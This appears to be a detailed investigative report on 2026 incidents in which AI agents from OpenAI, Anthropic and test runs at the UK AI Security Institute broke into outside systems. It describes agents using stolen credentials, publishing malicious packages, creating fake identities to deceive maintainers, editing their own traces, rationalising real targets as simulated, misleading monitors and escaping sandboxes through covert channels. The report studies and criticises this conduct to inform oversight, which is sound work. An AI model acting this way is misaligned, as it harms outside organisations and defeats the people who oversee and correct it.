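Sol made plain mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. METR was slow to catch some of its errors and expects that others remain. Sol was also too ready to take the agents' side. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second review, another copy of Sol suggested that the first had overstated the seriousness of the incident, because the agent had approval on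 the message board. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main fault of the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous".

This bias affects some findings much more than others. Anyone with the data could check fairly mechanically how many agents were on the board or who wrote a message. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less reliable, because it depended on Sol recognising deception, which Sol failed to do with the malicious change. METR warns that its scans could have missed stronger examples. OpenAI was running its own search for severe deception and had found nothing notable so far.

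Sol might also have lied. METR saw no sign of this but isn't confident that it would have noticed. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check. OpenAI might have refused to send its transcripts to a rival, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own machines.

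### What METR had asked for

In late July, just before the inquiry began, METR published a proposal for investigating AI models' propensities (what they tend to do and why) after an incident. The Decoder reports that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The proposal is a useful standard for judging what METR was then given.

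| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the research model that made up about 95 percent of the attackers |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, readable only at OpenAI's offices; no direct access to data in OpenAI's systems |
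| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| A search of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to find the cause | Outside the agreed scope |

The inquiry could therefore establish the agents' stated reasons but not what in their training had made those reasons persuasive. METR had already accepted in its proposal that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, with deeper work to follow.

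### Should such inquiries be compulsory?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was one of the sharpest critics of the inquiry's terms, even though Redwood helped conduct it. He told The Indian Express that the inquiry covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the secrecy. She said inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about their intellectual property.

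OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers and supported publication, and that it would use what it had learned to support later inquiries better. Both claims are fair but incomplete. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to leave details of a model's training unpublished, but not to end the period under study on 13 July, when the agents were still active inside OpenAI.

METR explains, mainly in a footnote, that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that it worried a harsh inquiry might discourage them from inviting outsiders next time. It admits that these concerns influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. It also argues that bringing in outside researchers early is very valuable and that OpenAI was forthcoming.

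METR was probably right to accept. If it had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, and OpenAI's technical report drew partly on METR's findings. Still, the footnote is a strong argument for compulsory inquiries, because even an honest investigator has a reason to be gentle with a company whose goodwill it needs to get into the next inquiry.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that companies should have to report incidents and containment failures, because nobody can judge how unusual the OpenAI case is while reporting is voluntary. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and wants to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. The newspaper describes both bills as bipartisan proposals for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

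A duty to report is much weaker than a duty to let investigators in. Air accident investigators can typically take the wreckage and the flight recorders without the airline's permission, and the airline doesn't choose which days they may examine. An equivalent for AI would need a severity threshold that triggers an inquiry, and legal power to obtain transcripts, models and training records.

Compulsion also has drawbacks. Companies might keep fewer records or let staff speak only with a lawyer present, whereas the nine researchers who talked to METR seem to have been unusually open. The investigators would also need secure facilities for studying dangerous models and far more than six days, since METR's team ran out of time to read much of the analysis from several of its searches.

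## Tests that reached real organisations: Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar in past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dates from April. The test machines had an open connection to the internet, so the models didn't need to escape from a sandbox.

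Nobody disputes that the models ran the commands without a person steering them. It is harder to determine whether the models exceeded their instructions or people had set the tests up wrongly. Anthropic at first put most of the blame on the set-up, but six weeks later it put much more of it on the models.

### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July. It used AI agents to search 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found suspicious runs that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified all three incidents.

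The search missed a fourth case. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across another set of runs with internet access. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems. Anthropic disclosed this case on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

A company that searches only the runs it thinks had internet access is likely to miss some, because it is wrong about what a misconfigured test could reach. Anthropic therefore widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

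The first scan was probably more reliable, because an agent that uses the internet tends to leave addresses in its transcript, whereas a model that reads another model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tried one of its regular monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol was similarly easy to mislead.

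### Telling the victims

Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. The two it reached had not noticed the incidents. It was still trying to reach the third on 30 July, when it published an account that did not name any of the organisations. By 9 September it had notified everyone affected, including the victim of the January break-in.

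Three days is quick, whatever the law required, but the victims had already gone weeks or months without knowing. Unlike Hugging Face, which detected its intruder itself, they would probably never have found out if OpenAI's announcement hadn't prompted Anthropic to look.

### What the models had been told

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers and helps run them, supplied the environments. The models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, though they had been through Anthropic's safety training.

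Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The statement about internet access was false, and it described the environment rather than forbidding the models to use the internet. If a model believed the statement, it could reasonably assume that any machine it reached was part of the exercise.

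Anthropic hadn't explicitly banned attacks on outsiders, so no model broke such a ban. But a prompt that doesn't mention outsiders hardly authorises attacking them either, so how to judge each model's conduct depends largely on how it interpreted the evidence it had. OpenAI's agents had much less excuse, since many of them wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task.

### Did the models notice that the targets were real?

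Irregular had given a fictional company a name that turned out to match a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its practice target, found the real company's website and attacked that instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of customer or other live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, it also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user account. The July account mentioned the data but not the deletion.

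The model also found accounts in the company's system that seemed to come from other capture-the-flag players. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them but doesn't say whose agents these were.

Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public store for Python software, because a document in the exercise suggested that the fictional company's systems would install it. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It spent most of the run trying to open an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic now believes they all belonged to security companies that were checking new packages. One of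 them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.

An unreleased research model's practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for a replacement, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into systems unrelated to the test. It later recognised the name of a real company, marked the company as out of scope and stopped.

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own practice target, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit eight times during the run, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the quit command from working. It also broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator rights, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. It never addressed in its reasoning whether it had permission.

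### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) Anthropic based this largely on the models' chain of thought, which kept describing real systems as parts of the exercise. In September it admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

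By then Anthropic had run experiments. The most useful method was to take a transcript up to a chosen point, edit the evidence the model could see, rerun the model from there many times and count how often it responded in a given way. Anthropic tried this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs that the network was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it took actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 percent.

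If the behaviour had depended on a sincere belief that the environment was simulated, that much doubt should have reduced it. The model dropped its original plan only when it received an unmistakable message that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

Another of Anthropic's comparisons can't separate bias from the effect of the false prompt. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the output of each action in isolation, judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real after only 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic treats the gap as a sign of bias, and some of it may be, but the copies hadn't seen the earlier context. The model in the incident had been told that there was no internet, which gave it a good reason to interpret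 the same evidence differently.

In replays of its transcript, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company about 69 percent of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old made almost no difference, which makes sense because the model already thought the company was real. Adding a notice that access wasn't permitted cut the figure to about 23 percent, nearly all of it reading rather than tampering. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero, so a clear instruction would probably have prevented this attack. The model could have worked out the problem for itself, though, because when Anthropic asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it always conceded that its actions weren't permitted.

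The July account reported that the research model had decided to stop, which Anthropic cited as a reason for cautious optimism. That decision now looks more like luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43 percent of the time. The figure could be much lower if a model that carries on once tends to keep carrying on, and Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

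Anthropic got far better results by telling the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. This is strong evidence that the set-up contributed. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit, but its quit command didn't work.

These experiments are limited because AI models graded most of the results, Anthropic was examining its own product, and the replays began partway through runs in which the models had already gone wrong. Anthropic also tried to compare what the models wrote with their internal activity, and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, though it rightly treats that result as inconclusive.

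### What Anthropic halted

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company paused outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused the riskier tasks it uses in reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk training tasks remained on hold until people could review them or a better monitor was ready.

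Before restarting, Anthropic built a monitor that watches for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes and searched recent transcripts for escapes. It found configuration mistakes that models had used, but none that had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

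Anthropic concedes that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. It has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several rules:

- Block internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision before the real test begins.
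- Check that the task can be solved.
- Write the limits into the prompt as orders rather than descriptions.
- Monitor the run live, and end it if the model leaves its scope.

The rule about prompts is sensible but may not hold through a long run. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope just before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40 percent. The model was already pursuing its plan in these replays, so an instruction at the start might work better. But the Mythos 5 run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and the effect of an initial instruction could fade over that many.

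Anthropic restarted its evaluations before it had finished working out why the models had misbehaved. OpenAI had done the same on 7 July, with bad results, but Anthropic took much longer to restart and first added a way to block escapes as they happened.

### Irregular, Meta and Google

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between it and Irregular, and said neither had known about it. It listed failures on both sides, including too little checking of the connection beforehand and no live monitoring of the logs. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is a decent way to treat a contractor but doesn't establish who was supposed to check the network.

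The division of work suggests that Irregular and Anthropic were both at fault. Irregular built the environments and chose the company name that matched a real one. Anthropic wrote the false statement into the prompt, removed the usual safeguards and supplied the quit command that failed. Either could have found the open connection with a simple test.

In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular spoke mainly about the wider problem. It said that advancing models needed "more carefully controlled" testing environments and that the discoveries showed the need for rigorous testing. It promised a white paper after further evaluation. Anthropic had said that Irregular was conducting its own investigation. The white paper will be most useful if it explains who specified the network settings and who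 approved them.

Meta in August and Google in September reported similar breaches in tests run by Irregular. Because three developers were involved, a mistake specific to Anthropic's setup is a less likely explanation, and Irregular's test environments deserve closer scrutiny. But each developer was still responsible for which systems its unreleased or less restricted models could reach.

### The UK AI Security Institute

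The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same weeks. It had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and show what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of a capture-the-flag challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

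Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. One member of the public was suspicious enough to open the code only in an isolated environment.

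On the morning of 28 July, a general alarm alerted AISI's security staff to data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the code it had proposed. Within an hour of the alarm, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models.

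The response was excellent, but the detection was partly luck. The agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, where the project was hosted. A less conspicuous route might not have set off the alarm, and nobody was watching the runs live. By the time it was detected, the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days. AISI says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

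Before going public, AISI notified GitHub, which confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service. They worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to inform the users the agents had contacted. AISI reports no resulting harm, although it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect. Taking up the maintainer's time and deceiving real people arguably count as small harms.

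According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful models. That seems unlikely here, because AISI doesn't sell models and its account is embarrassing mainly to itself. Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". "Accidentally" is fair to AISI, which intended no attack, but the agent used its fake identities deliberately.

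AISI hadn't told the agents to stay away from outsiders or to avoid deceiving people. It says it hadn't seemed clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

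AISI is now adding network controls and live monitoring that can block actions, and it checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI is also auditing its past evaluations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 23 October 2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

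### Does "misconfiguration" explain these cases?

| Case | Relevant instructions | Fault in the set-up | What the model did | Time from act to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | False statement that there was no internet; no stated limits | Open connection; broken quit command | Tried to give up, but also broke into a third party | Seven to eight months |
| Opus 4.7 | The same | Open connection; fictional company with a real company's name | Recognised a real company, assumed permission and carried on | Up to four months |
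| Mythos 5 at Anthropic | The same | Open connection | Explained away the evidence and published a malicious package | Up to four months |
| Research model | The same | Open connection; practice machine shut down too early | Broke into unrelated systems, then stopped | Up to four months |
| AISI's agents | No ban on involving outsiders; some prompts wrongly implied that the task required it | Prompt errors; no live monitoring of deliberate internet access | Deceived people and tried to plant malicious code | 7 to 10 days |

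A misconfiguration explains how Anthropic's models reached real organisations. As Anthropic says, none of the four incidents would have happened if the network had been sealed. Misconfiguration explains much less of what happened at AISI, where the connection was intentional.

Running different models through the same faulty test can show how much of their behaviour the set-up explains. AISI's figures come close to such a comparison. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. If every run had been independent and equally likely to go wrong, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten bad runs would be under one in a thousand.

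The runs weren't fully independent, because later agents reused accounts left by an earlier one. The faulty prompts may also have been unevenly spread, and a weaker model may behave well only because it isn't capable enough to find a worse option. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the model mattered a great deal.

Anthropic got a similar result with an artificial version of the problem, a capture-the-flag task with no solution inside its stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 12 percent for Sonnet 5. The gap between models is more informative than the percentages themselves, which mean little because another AI system was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly thought the setting was fake.

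The set-up explains the most about the early Opus 4.6 and the research model, which might well have stopped if they had been able to quit. It only partly explains Opus 4.7's behaviour, because that model needed an instruction that a careful person wouldn't have needed. "Misconfiguration" is a poor explanation for Mythos 5, which carried on when the evidence changed at Anthropic and deceived people at AISI. Anthropic wrote in September that its four incidents showed no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence. That may be true of those four, but the agent at AISI had altered traces of its own actions weeks before.

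The people who trained a model may also share the blame for its actions. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus on 80 training tasks it could cheat at. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a version trained this way carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. It suspects that such tasks contributed to the incidents, but it found no definite cause for Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence.

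Later models seem to behave better. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than earlier models' outputs did, so its behaviour in tests is a less certain guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

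METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. It may read transcripts from outside the incident period, employees may share confidential information with it, and the initial eight weeks can be extended by agreement. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report concerned the company's research and was separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

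## OpenAI after July 2026: searching past runs and pausing training

By late July, OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but not what else they had done in earlier months. It began searching its old records for other cases. It also paused work on its most advanced models, and paused it again in September when an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access.

### Searching the old records

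The review covers roughly 50 petabytes of data and could take months, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). If runs averaged ten megabytes, that would be about five billion runs, though some of the data may well be other kinds of record.

According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, OpenAI is looking for activity that nobody explicitly requested and that took place on outside systems. A program can fairly easily check whether an agent reached outside systems, because a transcript or network log usually shows which addresses it contacted. Deciding whether the activity was explicitly requested takes judgement. For example, an agent that has to look up school statistics has good reason to visit an education department's website, but whether it went too far depends on how it got the figures.

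OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company investigated the research model behind the intrusion by running its newest monitoring programs over agents' reasoning, actions and final answers. The search helped explain the intrusion and find more misconduct. In a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. Severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during one such run.

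OpenAI has said less about how people checked what the programs flagged. The same review found an intrusion into a Medicare statistics site, and OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about it. The company explained that it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

### What the search found

OpenAI had already acknowledged in August that the July agents had hacked four other services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). In mid-September it disclosed six further cases of misbehaviour. On 25 September it said it had notified dozens of outside organisations, some of them governments and universities. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists the main kinds of activity:

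- getting round access controls
- using passwords or keys that somebody had left exposed in public
- slipping commands into websites through their input fields
- reaching the internal workings of a service
- posting material that others had to clean up, such as messages on public wiki pages, which OpenAI calls "agent spam".

The press named the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the affected organisations. OpenAI generally withholds names and lets each organisation decide whether to go public. Government sites were affected partly because research tasks send models to authoritative sources.

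On the same day, OpenAI said its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It declined to say when this happened or whether the images showed real people (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*).

By 1 October, OpenAI was reported to have notified more than 100 organisations. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that this total covered notices sent by 26 September, a day after OpenAI had spoken of "dozens". Either OpenAI sent many notices at once or "dozens" was a loose description. OpenAI sends a notice if a model may have bypassed a security control, made a service less available or otherwise harmed a site, so the total isn't a count of break-ins and could include a vandalised wiki page as well as a stolen database. OpenAI still considers Hugging Face the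 worst case it has found.

### False alarms and misses

Serious incidents are rare, so even an accurate search produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company searches a billion runs, of which 1,000 contain a serious incident. Its first program catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. It flags 950 real incidents and about a million harmless runs.

A second, more careful program might dismiss 99.9 percent of the false alarms and keep 90 percent of the real incidents. Staff would then have about 1,855 cases to read, more than half of them harmless. The two programs would have missed 145 serious incidents. The company could catch more of these by making the programs more sensitive, but staff would have many more false alarms to read.

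The misses are also hard to count. If staff read 100,000 randomly chosen dismissed runs, they would have less than a 2 percent chance of finding any of the 145. They could plant known incidents in the data and see how many the programs catch, but that only tests the programs on the kinds of incident staff think to plant.

OpenAI used what it learned from the Hugging Face investigation to make its monitor better at catching the same types of behaviour. That was sensible, but a monitor tuned this way may be much worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

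Reports from outsiders are a useful check on OpenAI's list of incidents because they don't depend on OpenAI's programs. If outsiders reported twenty incidents and fifteen were already on the list, it would be roughly three-quarters complete, assuming those twenty were typical. The evidence so far isn't reassuring. Seetharaman and colleagues write that researchers reported previously unknown activity on 25 September, two months after OpenAI's first disclosure.

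### The pauses

These pauses are separate from the July lock on the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Length | What it required before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an unreleased model built for long tasks | The model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub | Apparently over by 20 July, when OpenAI disclosed it | Monitoring of whole sessions, new tests and changed training |
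| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Tests of behaviour and safeguards, and "more evidence of alignment" |
| Training and tool use by the most capable models | An agent in training got past an internet restriction on 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs after OpenAI's own agents had attacked its defences |
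| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Still on hold on 18 November | More time to meet safety standards |

### July: the long-task model

OpenAI disclosed the first pause on 20 July, a day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI had found that the model retained instructions less reliably in long runs, and changed the training to correct this. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI also changed its monitoring to track the direction of a whole session, not only whether each action is allowed. The monitoring can pause the model if it seems to be working around an instruction. OpenAI also wrote new tests based on incidents it had seen in use, and let users inspect the model's actions in long sessions.

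These conditions were well chosen because the repairs addressed a fault OpenAI had identified. Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 had shown a similar weakness. But tests based on past incidents are a weak guide to new kinds of failure, and the tuned monitor has the same limitation.

### August: a partial pause

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then cleared jobs one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which seems to have ended by then. Many jobs involving Astra remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, and it prioritized moving safety research.

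The two-week pause covered only the latest models "intended for deployment". The research model behind the intrusion was never meant for release, so such a pause wouldn't have stopped it. OpenAI had already cut off access to that model, but other internal research models could have done the same, and the earlier restrictions on running code did more to limit them than the pause did.

OpenAI set no measurable threshold for restarting its largest run. On 26 August it said the run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence. *Path to Astra*, which the company published in September, says the run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI may have had most of the evidence by the 26th, but outsiders can't tell what persuaded it to restart the run.

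The new rule on alerts is much clearer. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security limit, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the on-call staff let the run continue without fully understanding it. The monitoring needs roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. The rule depends on a low rate of false alarms, because staff who have to stop work every night for harmless alerts will soon want to relax it.

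### September: 11 days to test the walls

*What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that Zinner credits jointly to a bot, retells OpenAI's report on the incident of 20 September. A model in training had to identify the author of a public blog post from a set of clues. Its search tool kept returning irrelevant results, and its attempts to reach the big search engines failed. It then found a network service that could still connect outside the sandbox, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France as a test, then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen passed on clues about the author, and the other four sought a way to browse the live web or a second route out of the sandbox.

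The 11-day pause seems reasonable even though no serious damage appears to have followed, because the model had got out of the environment that was supposed to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. OpenAI had already removed live internet access and built what it calls an "offline world" of saved web pages for models to practise on, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models.

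During the pause, OpenAI red-teamed its research environment by having teams of its own agents attack it. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and measuring how long it took to load. They found weaknesses in almost all of the few connected services OpenAI had kept for logging, measurement and login checks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

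OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted training on 1 October. It told the public on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's main evidence, that the tests had found no route to the internet that was both trivial to use and hidden from the company's monitors. Routes that are difficult to exploit could still exist, as could easy ones that the monitors would detect, so the claim depends heavily on the monitors.

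The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

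OpenAI doesn't appear to have named the person or committee that approved the restart. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models with dangerous abilities, OpenAI's leaders decide on safeguards after the Safety Advisory Group advises them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, but says only that the group "may" review the company's conclusions.

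OpenAI now trains models without live internet access. It says this will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: holding back a release

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. In November, OpenAI still cited the model as an example of one it was holding back.

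Cancelling a release protects customers and anyone their agents might harm. It protects much less against an escape during testing, which is how the Hugging Face incident happened. A company can keep training and testing a shelved model, so everyone else's safety still depends on the company's sandboxes and monitors.

### Pausing whole families, and who decides when to restart

OpenAI's repair in early July failed, and agents with the same training soon got out again, which shows why it can be worth pausing a whole family of models. If training has reinforced a habit, every later version built on the same run may share it, and finding out which ones do can take months. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

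Pausing by model family is still awkward, because a different internal model took part in the activity of 19 July. The September pause was better in this respect because it covered OpenAI's most capable models regardless of family. But wide pauses are expensive and can also delay research into making the models safer.

OpenAI itself decides when to pause, what must change and whether it has changed enough. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that competition makes this unreliable, because every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. She notes that since 2025 OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. She also writes that OpenAI released Astra even though safety testers had told the company they couldn't determine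 whether it was safe, partly because it recognised about half the tests as tests.

OpenAI accepted real delays and costs, and published embarrassing findings about its own defences. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI calls that standard "aspirational", and a company that writes its own safety case can still be too easily convinced by it.

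An outside reviewer would help most if OpenAI agreed the conditions for restarting with them before the pause ended and let them test the repairs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had no such role in the inquiry into the July attack. A company might be slower to pause voluntarily, however, if it needed someone else's permission to restart. That is a good reason to give companies less discretion over pausing too, at least after an agent has broken into another organisation.

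## Australia's Medicare portal: notice, government and police

Among the old cases that OpenAI found by searching its records, the intrusion into an Australian health statistics site is one of the best publicly documented. On 23 November 2026, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out day by day. The messages show how the warning began as an unread email and later reached the prime minister's office, a route that companies and governments seldom disclose.

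Dates and times below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, which was 17 hours ahead of San Francisco in those months. The agent entered the site at around 4 or 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, which was late morning on Thursday 18 June in California. OpenAI's email about it arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, just under 83 days later. The press has usually given the gap as 84 days by counting from 18 June to 10 September, which mixes an American date with an Australian one.

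### What the agent did

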